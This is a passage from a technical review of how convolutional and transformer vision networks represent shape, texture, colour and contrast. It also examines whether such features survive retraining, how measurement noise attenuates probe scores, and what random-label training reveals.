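For each unit $i$, the correlation $\rho_i$ was computed between its values for the first and second images of the pairs. A unit that responds only to texture should give similar values within a texture pair and unrelated values within a shape pair. If the values are normally distributed, the mutual information between the two images' values is at least $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2)$, so the correlation can serve as a measure of what the unit encodes.

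The next step converts correlations into a number of units. The researchers add up the correlations over all $D$ units to get a score $s_{\text{shape}}$ and a score $s_{\text{texture}}$, and set a baseline score $s_0=D$ for everything else. The estimated number of shape units is

$$D\,\frac{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}+e^{s_{\text{texture}}}+e^{s_0}},$$

and the formula for texture is the same with $s_{\text{texture}}$ on top. Taken literally, with 2,048 units, the baseline would swamp any realistic sum of correlations and leave almost no units for shape or texture. The actual calculation must therefore rescale the scores, and the results depend on how it does so.

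The estimates for the last stage of several networks, each with 2,048 units, were:

| Network | Training images | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet152 (deeper) | ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet9 (sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels) | ImageNet | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet50 | Repainted ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The differences between networks make sense. BagNet9 sees only tiny patches, so it can't follow a long outline, and it has the fewest shape units. Training on repainted images, whose texture no longer reveals the object, raises the number of shape units. But the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. Since even BagNet9 has 276 "shape units", most of ResNet50's 349 may reflect local edges or the scaling of the formula rather than whole shapes. Islam and colleagues warn that the numbers depend on settings such as the baseline, and recommend using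 the method to compare networks.

The shape and texture labels are also broad, because two versions of the same photograph share background layout as well as object shape, and style transfer usually changes colours along with texture. With these caveats, ResNet50's estimated share of shape units rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the fifth, while its share of texture units fell from 42.2% to 33.8%.

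### Reading an object's outline

Islam and colleagues also tested shape more directly. They froze each network and trained a small read-out to predict which pixels belonged to an object. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over object and background. With a single-layer read-out, ResNet50's scores were:

| Stage of ResNet50 | Score for the outline |
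|---|---|
| First | 44.7% |
| Second | 52.7% |
| Third | 59.6% |
| Fourth | 70.8% |
| Fifth | 70.6% |
| All five together | 77.3% |

The last stage of an untrained ResNet50 scored 48.0%, and a network trained entirely for this task scored 80.2%. Training on ImageNet made outlines much easier to read out, even though the network was trained only to name objects. Most of this improvement came early in training. With a separate read-out at each point, the score was 77.1% after 10 epochs (passes through the training images) and 79.4% at the end.

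An accurate outline is enough to calculate an object's area, circularity and elongation. But the read-out received maps that preserved positions in the image, so this doesn't show that a linear probe could recover those descriptors from a list of averaged units.

How well the outline could be read out also depended on texture. When Islam and colleagues tested the ImageNet network and its read-out on repainted photographs, the score dropped to 45.7%. The network trained on repainted images scored 60.3% on the same test. Part of the ImageNet network's drop could come from the read-out, which was trained only on ordinary photographs.

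Removing units cast further doubt on the labels, because outline information was not confined to the "shape units". Without the 300 units most associated with shape, the single-layer score for the ImageNet network fell from 70.6% to 61.6%. Removing 300 units associated with neither shape nor texture lowered it almost as much, to 62.9%. Researchers separately dispute whether networks rely on texture when they name an object.

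### Interest points and human gaze

Some expert-defined methods, such as SIFT and SURF, mark distinctive points in an image rather than measuring a whole object. SIFT favours edges, while SURF favours corners. To compare these methods with networks, researchers used 1,003 photographs that 15 people had each viewed for three seconds while a device tracked their gaze. For every feature map in a chosen layer of seven networks, they found the position of the strongest response and traced it back to the photograph. They then smoothed each set of points into a density map and compared the density maps.

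In most networks, the points that people looked at agreed better with the deeper layers than with the early ones. One score measures whether one set of points falls in the dense regions of another, with chance at 50%. The best network layer reached 79% and SURF reached 73%. SIFT and SURF agreed closely with each other, as did many of the networks, but the networks agreed less closely with the expert-defined methods.

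Some of the agreement between networks was an artefact of their coarse final maps. The last layers of DenseNet and ResNet have few positions, so their points form a similar grid on almost any photograph. Their density maps had a rank correlation of 0.75, but their points scored only about 58% on the test of dense regions. A SURF point and a network's strongest response can also fall on the same eye for different reasons, so agreement about location is weak evidence of agreement about content.

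### Asking people to name the dimensions

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, started from the representation instead of a list of properties. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 24,102 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In each of 20 million sets of three photographs, they found the two with the most similar representations, measured by the dot product, and marked the third as the odd one out. People had made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices of the same kind.

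The researchers then gave each image a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjusted these lists until they predicted the choices. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions accounted for 84% of the variance in similarity between images. Twelve people looked at the images with high values on each network dimension and suggested names for it. Two experts classified all the network and human dimensions as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear.

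The network's visual dimensions included "round", "green" and "stringy", and others represented boxy or tube-like shapes. Its semantic dimensions included food, technology and the home. A dimension for green, organic things was mixed, meaning both visual and semantic. The experts judged six network dimensions and five human ones to be unclear in nature. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions were more common in the network. Four other networks showed the same difference, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. In VGG-16, visual dimensions were most dominant in the early layers.

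Shape thus appears in the network's representation even though no one searched for it. All 70 dimensions could be predicted from the 4,096 units of the tested layer with an $R^2$ above 0.75. But a dimension that people call "round" is not the same as circularity. Mahner and colleagues found that names can hide large differences. On one dimension related to animals, the network gave high values to cages and mesh and very low values to some animals. Correlating the "round" dimension with circularity computed from object outlines would show how closely the two agree.

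The method also favours properties that strongly affect similarity. If size had only a small effect on how similar the network's representations of different photographs were, it might not get its own dimension, even if a probe could recover it perfectly.

### Changing real photographs

Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, varied properties of photographs independently, as earlier work had done with renderings. They changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each ImageNet picture, flipped it horizontally, rotated it and blurred part of it, applying these changes in a random order. A second set of changes included converting the picture to greyscale and erasing a rectangle. For each unit, they computed the share of the variance explained by each change and by the photograph's category, as Aubry and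 Russell had done with their variables for whole layers. They also used Shapley values, which divide up the variance by averaging each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be added. Unlike the simple shares, Shapley values remain valid when the variables depend on each other.

AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 all responded strongly to loss of colour and changes in hue. In deeper layers, image changes generally explained less of the variance and image category explained more, although some deep units stayed sensitive to simple changes. Units sensitive to greyscale also tended to be sensitive to saturation in early layers and to hue in deeper layers.

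The networks' accuracy followed a similar pattern. ResNet18 classified 69.7% of the original photographs correctly, but only 55.3% after hue changes and 55.9% in greyscale. Brightness changes lowered its accuracy to 64.0% and contrast changes to 61.6%. These results don't establish that hue generally matters more than brightness, because there is no natural way to make a hue shift and a brightness change equally large.

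Newer networks differ in how many layers retain information about simple visual properties. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) grouped 900 images by such properties, including colour warmth (the balance of red and blue) and texture complexity (how much edge strength varies), and measured how often an image's nearest neighbours in a representation were in the same group. DINOv2 and iGPT, two networks trained without labels, stayed sensitive to these properties until their late layers. In iGPT's middle layer, 51% of neighbours shared a group. ViT and ConvNeXt grouped images more by content in their late layers.

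*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested colour more directly, using linear probes on five networks to predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. The probes were tested on kinds of object that were not in their training data. They did worse on greyscale images, so they had relied at least partly on visible colour and not only on recognising the object.

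### Contrast and colour in CLIP

The most direct comparison with formulas uses paintings instead of photographs. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) found that the first two principal components of CLIP's representation largely separated paintings by people from paintings by AI, and then compared these components with simple descriptors.

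| Descriptor | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Mean luminance | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of luminance | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Local contrast | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Edge contrast | 0.36 | −0.20 |

The original table labels these values $R^2$, but Asperti describes them as correlations, which would explain the negative signs. If they are correlations, even edge contrast accounts for only 13% of the variance in the first component, and mean luminance for about 1%.

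CLIP's components may correlate with contrast only because they separate the AI paintings from the human ones. Contrast, measured as the standard deviation of luminance, averaged 22.6 in the AI paintings and 17.2 in the human ones, so any component that separates the groups will tend to correlate with it. Calculating the correlations within each group would show whether the components are related to contrast apart from this difference.

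Asperti also reports that the descriptors correlate between 0.86 and 1 with each other, and concludes that combining them would add little. These figures are probably not ordinary correlations. Saturation in the AI paintings had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and edge contrast had a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 3.8. If we skip the step of subtracting the means, two completely unrelated descriptors with these values would score

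$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{0.15^2}{0.36^2}\right)\left(1+\frac{3.8^2}{10.8^2}\right)}}\approx 0.87,$$

which is the reported value. The same calculation gives 0.91 for saturation and the standard deviation of luminance, again matching the report. The descriptors may therefore overlap much less than Asperti concludes, and a regression that combines them would be worth trying.

Edge descriptors were much more informative when they preserved the arrangement of edges, which includes information about shape, than when they recorded only the overall mix of directions. Asperti divided each painting into a 23 × 23 grid of overlapping patches and counted the edge directions in each patch, a method called a histogram of oriented gradients. A linear model using all the patches reached an $R^2$ of 0.30 for the first component and 0.32 for the second. Averaging over the patches reduced these values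 to at most 0.06 and 0.05.

Neither result shows how much colour or contrast information the whole representation contains. CLIP's representation has 768 units, and saturation could be perfectly readable from directions other than the two Asperti studied.

### How photographs differ from cells

Islam and colleagues estimated that ResNet50 has about twice as many texture units as shape units, which resembles the pattern in cell images. The other evidence suggests a larger role for shape. Shape explained more variance than colour in AlexNet, outlines could be read from ResNet50, and VGG-16 had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-like objects.

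One reason for the difference may be that "shape" covers different things. An armchair and a stool differ far more in shape than two nuclei with slightly different roundness, and larger differences are easier to detect. Shape also helps identify objects, whereas a drug may change a cell's staining without visibly changing its outline.

In a fluorescence image, brightness reflects the amount of stain, which often depends on the treatment. In a photograph, it depends heavily on lighting and exposure, which usually reveal little about what the object is. Brightness is therefore less useful to a network trained to name objects and may take up less of its representation, although a probe might still recover it.

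Processing may also matter, since Treis and colleagues averaged representations over all the cells in a well, while Islam and colleagues read outlines from maps that kept every position. Photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, like those Islam and colleagues used, would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could compute each object's area, circularity, mean brightness and texture contrast, then fit the same linear probes as for single cells, with an untrained network as a baseline.

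## Which features survive when a network is trained again or differently?

Retraining a network from a new random seed reorders and partly mixes its units, but the new representation usually shares most of its variance with the old one. Researchers know much less about whether a particular expert-defined feature, such as the length of a nucleus, can still be read from the representation. These questions involve three kinds of stability, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

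### Units, subspaces and descriptors

In the earlier example, a representation contains the brightness of a nucleus, with variance 10, and its length, with variance 1. Suppose the two properties are unrelated and each has its own unit.

Retraining might produce a network whose units are the sum and the difference of brightness and length, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The old length unit would then have no close counterpart, since its correlation with the best match is only 0.30. But the new units together would still recover both properties exactly.

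Retraining might instead produce one unit for brightness and one for texture. The brightness unit would survive perfectly, and the two networks would share a direction that holds 10/11, or 91%, of the original variance, but the retrained network would no longer represent the length of the nucleus.

- **Units** are stable if each unit in one network has a close counterpart in the other.
- **The subspace** is stable if weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the units of the other.
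- **Agreement with a descriptor** is stable if we can fit a new probe to each network and get about the same held-out score.

If the subspace is perfectly stable, every descriptor can be read equally well from both networks, at least by a probe without a regularization penalty, but 91% stability does not guarantee this for any single descriptor.

### Do individual units come back?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran an early test in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet four times, with a different random seed each time. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. For each unit in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for the unit whose activations correlated most highly with that unit's across those images.

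In the first layer, which has 96 units, the units' correlations with their best matches ranged from about 0.3 to almost 1, so some units reappeared nearly unchanged. The weakest matches may be little stronger than those between unrelated units, because each was the best of 96 candidates that all respond to the same pixels. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

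Li and colleagues then required each unit to have its own partner. Many pairs stayed the same, but where the partner changed, the correlation was often much lower. They suggested that networks can use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, the sixth unit ends up with an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them.

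A newer experiment, reported in *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), gives a much lower figure for unit stability, but uses a different measure. Li and Ni trained three copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They correlated each of the 512 units in the last layer before the classifier with the unit in the same position in another copy. The average correlation was 0.003.

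Since units have no fixed order, this result would be close to zero even if the second network had exactly the same units in a different order. Li and Ni didn't test how many units would have a good match after reordering.

### How much of the subspace comes back?

Li and Ni next used the Procrustes method to rotate one network's representation onto another's. They fitted the rotation on half of the test images and measured the correlations on the other half. The average correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.813 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.005 to 0.902 on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. When they fitted the rotation on between 25% and 75% of the CIFAR-100 images, the average stayed between 0.807 and 0.817, so the result depends little on the split.

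Training only partly determines the axes of this layer. The classifier's weights can undo a rotation, but most rotations would produce negative values, which the layer's activation function doesn't allow.

A correlation of 0.813 sounds as though most features survive, but it is an average that favours large components. Suppose that the principal components of two networks have the same variances $\lambda_i$ after standardising the units, and that component $i$ of one network correlates at $c_i$ with component $i$ of the other and with nothing else. The average correlation after alignment is then

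$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Every component could agree at 0.81, or the components that hold 81% of the variance could agree perfectly while the rest have nothing in common. In the second case, a descriptor that depends on the remaining 19% would be lost.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found a pattern closer to the second possibility. They took each principal component $u$ of one network trained on CIFAR-10 and multiplied it by $YY^\top$, the table of dot products between the representations of the images in a second network trained from a different seed. If the second network has the same component, the result points in the same direction as $u$. The directions matched mainly for the largest components. In the last layer before the classifier, which has 64 units, the networks shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of categories.

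This method can miss small components that both networks contain. Suppose that 98% of the variance of $u$ lies along a component with variance 1 in the second network, and the other 2% along one with variance 100. A linear probe on the second network would recover $u$ exactly. But multiplying by $YY^\top$ magnifies the 2% so much that the cosine between the result and $u$ is only 0.21, where 1 means the same direction. So the finding is good evidence that large components are stable, but weaker evidence that small ones are not.

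Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The two groups had similar early layers, but their later layers were less similar. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so the similarity in early layers came from training and not just from the architecture.

### What one network can reconstruct from another

Predicting one network's units from another's avoids the problem with small components more directly. In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks to recognise 200 species of birds. They then trained a small network to reconstruct a layer of one from the same layer of the other, using a linear part and up to three nonlinear steps. They measured instability as the share of the layer's variance that the reconstruction missed.

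| Layer | Different seeds | Different halves of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16, fourth group of layers | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, fifth group of layers | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

The reconstruction recovered between 80% and 91% of the variance in AlexNet and VGG-16, and most of the recovered variance was linear. In the fifth group of VGG-16, the linear part of the reconstruction had a variance of 0.88, the first two nonlinear parts had 0.03 and 0.004, and the unreconstructed part had 0.22. A linear probe is therefore reasonable for comparing these networks.

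The instability of ResNet-34 fell from 0.776 to 0.275 when the two networks were trained on different images, which is odd because different images shouldn't make them more alike. Liang and colleagues attribute the high value to overfitting, since a deep network needs more images than the bird collection provided, but that doesn't explain why the instability fell when the collection was halved. One of the two values is probably unrepresentative.

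The researchers also tested whether the unshared part was useful. They replaced a layer of one network with its reconstruction from the other network and retrained the layers above. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 35% to about 38%, and VGG-16's from 43% to about 45%. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 improved by around one percentage point or less. The part that changes with the seed contributed little to recognising birds, but it could still contain descriptors that hardly help to identify a species, such as a photograph's overall brightness.

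### Comparing networks concept by concept

A single share of variance doesn't show which features were lost. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) tried to identify them by breaking each representation into patterns that people can inspect.

One study took one category of image at a time, cut the images into patches and passed the patches through a network. It then approximated the table of activations as $A \approx UW$. Each of the ten rows of $W$ is a recurring pattern of activity across the units, called a concept, and the matching column of $U$ records how strongly each patch shows it. To test whether a second network has the same concept, the study used a linear probe to predict that column of $U$ from the second network's units. The probe was fitted with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. The score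 is the correlation between predicted and actual values on images not used to fit the probe.

One test of the method used a planted feature. A ResNet-18 was trained with a pink square on 70% of its pictures of a duck, the common eider, so the square was a useful clue. Another was trained with the square on half of all pictures, whatever the bird, so the square was useless as a clue. The second network's units did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two other eider concepts well.

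Two ResNet-18 networks trained on bird photographs had highly similar concepts when only the random seed differed. Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data made the concepts slightly less similar. Adding photographs of cars reduced the similarity more, and starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced it the most.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also used the bird photographs to further train two larger networks, DINO and MAE, which other researchers had pretrained with different objectives. The average similarity was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, and 0.89 between two copies of DINO that were further trained with different seeds. Both copies started from the same pretrained weights, so two copies trained independently from the beginning would probably agree less.

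Some important concepts had no good match. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells that the units of a small vision transformer predicted poorly. This concept was named by looking at the patches with the highest values, and another person might have named it differently. Researchers could apply the method to expert-defined features by replacing the column of $U$ with a descriptor, which would make the method an ordinary probe repeated across networks.

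Researchers have studied a similar question in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that changing only the autoencoder's random seed can produce substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

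The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them did less damage to the reconstruction. They didn't return individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace in each run. Some overlap was inevitable, because that subspace effectively filled around 60% of the available dimensions. GPT-2 stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested the stability of the dictionary, not of a retrained network.

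### Following a named descriptor across networks

To measure how stable a descriptor is, we can train several variants of the network, fit the same type of probe to each and score all the probes on the same held-out images. Suppose the probes' predictions for five seeds have correlations of 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.58 with nucleus length. The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.021.

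Some of this spread is measurement error, because the number of images is limited. We can estimate the error by drawing new training and test sets at random, with replacement, from the existing ones. For each draw, we refit all five probes and record how much the differences between their scores change. If wells or patients contribute several images each, we should draw whole wells or patients. The variance that remains for the networks is

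$$s^2_{\text{networks}} = s^2_{\text{observed}} - s^2_{\text{error}}.$$

With an error of 0.020, this gives $0.00045-0.00040=0.00005$, or a standard deviation of about 0.007. Nearly all of the observed spread would then be measurement error, with little sign that the seed matters.

Three seeds are too few for this calculation. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the value estimated from three networks. With 20 networks, it runs from 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

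A descriptor that scores zero in every network has no spread, so a small spread alone doesn't show that a feature survives retraining. Networks with equal scores can also capture different parts of a descriptor. If the predictions of two probes each correlate at 0.60 with nuclear length, they could correlate with each other at anything from −0.28 to 1. Comparing the predictions image by image shows whether both networks capture the same part.

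Very few studies appear to have tested whether named descriptors survive retraining. The closest is a simulation in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran, 2021). Sankaran generated 10,000 small images of tissue with three types of cell, controlling properties such as the number of cells, their sizes and how they clustered, and calculated an artificial prognosis for each image from these properties.

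Sankaran then compared three ways of learning features. A convolutional network learned to predict the prognosis. A variational autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct the images without seeing the prognosis. The third method, random convolutional features, used small patches cut at random from the training images as filters, without optimising them. He repeated each method 20 times on resampled training images.

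In the pairs of runs shown, many units correlated with the number of cells and with the size of the first cell type. Properties that controlled the spatial arrangement of the cells correlated weakly with the units or not at all. No unit represented only one property, and units didn't correspond between runs.

To compare whole representations, he reduced each one to a few dimensions, rotated all 20 into a common position and calculated

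$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert Z_b-M\rVert^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of runs, $Z_b$ is the aligned representation from run $b$ and $M$ is their average. A lower value means a more stable subspace. Random convolutional features were the most stable and the convolutional network's features the least. High stability is therefore no proof that training discovered something, since the most stable method involved no training of the filters.

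The amount of training data also mattered. When only 15% of the images were used for learning, the features were highly unstable and had little relationship to the prognosis. Sankaran also applied the methods to real tissue from 41 breast cancer patients, where the autoencoder represented samples with many tumour cells per immune cell much more consistently than samples with few.

This simulation comes close to tracking named descriptors, but cell number and size were settings of the simulation, not measurements from the images. Sankaran also used CCA to compare the aligned features with all the properties together, and did not report a held-out score for each property in each of the 20 runs.

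The consistent ranking that Treis and colleagues found suggests that the order of broad groups, such as texture above shape, is stable across pretrained networks and datasets. But they had only one training run per configuration, so their results can't show whether, say, the elongation of the nucleus would be equally readable after training with a new seed. Aubry and Russell's measurements, from the other main study of real descriptors, have the same limitation.

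### When the descriptor itself is noisy

A descriptor may score poorly because its own values are unreliable. Microscope noise, focus and small errors in a cell's outline all change the measurement. Its reliability is the share of its variance that would repeat if we measured the same cells again. If the true values have variance $\tau^2$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the reliability is

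$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Independent errors increase the variance of the descriptor but not its covariance with the representation, so they lower the correlation. Errors in the representation have the same effect. Spearman worked out the combined result in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y},$$

where $\rho_X$ is the reliability of the representation (here, of the probe's prediction) and $\rho_Y$ is that of the descriptor. The loss is called attenuation.

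Suppose a representation has a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.8 with each of two descriptors. The observed correlation would be $0.8\sqrt{0.9\times0.95}\approx0.74$ for a descriptor with a reliability of 0.95, and $0.8\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}\approx0.54$ for one with a reliability of 0.5. The network would appear to explain 55% of the variance in the first descriptor and 29% in the second, although it represents both equally well. Even with a true correlation of 1, the observed correlation for the less reliable descriptor would be only 0.67.

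Averaging repeated measurements helps. If one measurement has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ has

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

Measuring the noisy descriptor four times would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and its expected score from 0.54 to 0.68, with no change to the network.

The kind of repeat needed depends on which source of variation is being measured. Running CellProfiler twice on the same image with the same settings gives the same numbers, which would wrongly suggest a reliability of 1. To measure the reliability of its features, researchers need to photograph and outline the cells again. A second photograph also shows how sensitive the network's representation is to image noise, but measuring its sensitivity to the random seed requires a second training run. Because units don't match between runs, researchers should compare the probes' predictions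 or align the representations before comparing them.

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$ can give a very poor estimate of the true agreement when the reliabilities are low, as Li and Ni showed. They compared two scores for how difficult each CIFAR-100 training image is for a network, separately for each of the 100 categories and using two seeds. In 70 categories, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in size, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest value was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers makes the result unstable.

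Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2, this rule left 87% of runs uncorrected when there were 50 images or other units of measurement. With 500, it left only 12% uncorrected and reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

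The correction also assumes that errors in the descriptor and the representation are independent, but they often aren't, because both come from the same image. If a cell is out of focus, the measured texture falls and the network's representation changes too, so a probe can partly predict the measurement error from the representation. This raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further. Li and Ni had a similar problem with scores from the same training run, whose errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation with two seeds, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the result by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different runs. With microscope images, researchers could compute the descriptor from one photograph of a cell and the representation from another.

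Attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement noise, may also explain the low shape scores in Cell Painting. For noise alone to make shape score half as high as texture, shape's reliability would have to be a quarter of texture's, because the correlation depends on the square root of reliability. Averaging over many cells reduces random errors in their outlines, which makes such a large difference less likely. But reliability also depends on how much the true values vary. If most treatments barely change the shape of cells, much of the remaining difference between wells will be noise. The datasets contain several wells for each treatment, so researchers could estimate each descriptor's reliability without a new experiment.

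## Do images, architecture and learning order explain which features are stable?

Some features return almost every time researchers retrain a network, while others come and go. There are three main explanations:

- **Image statistics:** properties that vary a lot across the training images end up in the representation whatever the labels are.
- **Architecture:** the design of the layers makes some features readable before any training, and training leaves many of them in place.
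- **Ease and order of learning:** networks learn some features sooner than others, so two runs may share the early ones and differ in the rest.

These explanations overlap, because high variance helps make a feature quick to learn. The evidence is indirect, since most of it concerns broad properties such as colour or fine detail rather than descriptors such as the length of a nucleus.

### Training on random labels

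If image statistics determine what a network learns, it should learn much the same features when its labels are assigned at random. A network trained on random labels can only memorise its training images, so any features it shares with one trained on correct labels can't come from the meaning of the labels.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, ran this test on the first layer of convolutional networks. Each unit there applies a filter, which is a set of weights $w_k$ for a small patch of the image. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values, so the patches have 27 principal components $u_i$. In photographs, the components with the most variance are smooth, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and the components with the least variance are fine patterns. The energy profile records how strongly the $K$ filters respond to each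 component:

$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2}.$$

Rotating or reordering the filters doesn't change the profile, so we can compare networks without matching their units. The table gives correlations between the profiles of VGG11 networks, except in the second row, which compares VGG11 with ResNet18. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
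|---|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Training therefore changed the profile completely, and in nearly the same way whether or not the labels were meaningful. The task didn't require this profile, because deep networks performed about as well when Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest.

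To explain the profile, they analysed a simple linear network whose labels are unrelated to the individual components. After $t$ training steps of size $\eta$, its profile is approximately

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the variance of component $i$ across the patches. Early in training, this is proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the filters respond most to the components that vary most. After very long training, it is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. The filters then amplify the weak components until all of them contribute equally to the layer's output, which is called whitening. Real training stops somewhere in between, and the filters respond most to patterns of intermediate fineness.

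The formula correlated with the profiles of real networks at 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA. Chowers and Weiss chose $t$ to fit each network, which improves the fit somewhat. But when they changed the data by stretching every patch along one component, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted.

In another test, they made the labels depend on a component. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how strongly their patches expressed it and split the ranking into ten equal classes. The correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. Image statistics thus determine the profile only when the labels are unrelated to the strength of the components. Common photograph collections meet this condition, but microscopy images may not, because a drug can change how strongly a dye stains the cell.

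The profile also shows how strongly the filters weight each component, not whether the component can be recovered from their outputs. A layer with 64 filters computes more than enough weighted sums to recover all 27 components, even with random weights, so a linear probe on the filters' outputs could do equally well before and after training.

### Deeper layers depend on the labels

Training on random labels also affects layers beyond the first. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the principal components of the weights align with those of the data. Networks first trained on random labels then learned new images faster than networks trained from scratch.

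But this similarity weakens with depth. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) separates how a convolutional layer detects local patterns within each feature map from how it combines different maps. The local patterns were nearly the same across layers, datasets and filter sizes, and also appeared with random labels.

Guth and Ménard then fixed these patterns before training VGG-type networks, so the networks learned only the combinations. They rotated the layers of two networks into alignment and compared their weight statistics. On their scale, 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation, and 1 is roughly the most that two networks with the same weight statistics could reach.

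Two networks trained from different seeds on true labels were highly similar, as were two networks trained on different sets of random labels, at least up to the fifth layer. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels was only about 0.2. The deeper layers therefore have at least two reproducible solutions for the same photographs, and the labels determine which one they learn.

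Networks trained on true labels from two separate sets of 100 ImageNet categories still had similar weights over several layers, although the similarity faded with depth. This similarity may come from the general task of recognising objects, which random labels remove.

This is strong evidence against the idea that image statistics alone determine what the deeper layers learn. It is weaker evidence about descriptors, because Guth and Ménard compared weights and did not fit probes. Brightness or roundness could be equally readable from two layers even if their weights were quite different. The networks with random labels also trained for four times as long, which could account for some of the difference.

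### Features that are readable before training

An untrained network gives a direct test of the architecture explanation, because its weights contain nothing learned from the images. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used two sets of artificial pictures to see what linear classifiers could read from such networks:

- **Navon:** each picture shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.
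- **Trifeature:** each picture shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle.

On the Navon pictures, the classifiers identified both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional stage of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% for guessing. With ResNet50, the accuracy was about 25%. On the Trifeature pictures, colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture. The classifiers identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional stage of AlexNet and from ResNet50.

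Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to name one of the properties. That property became easier to read from the network, unless accuracy was already at the maximum. The properties irrelevant to the task became harder to read than in the untrained network, though accuracy usually stayed above chance.

When two properties each predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. The less well represented property was sometimes harder to read out than in the untrained network, even though it was enough to solve the task by itself.

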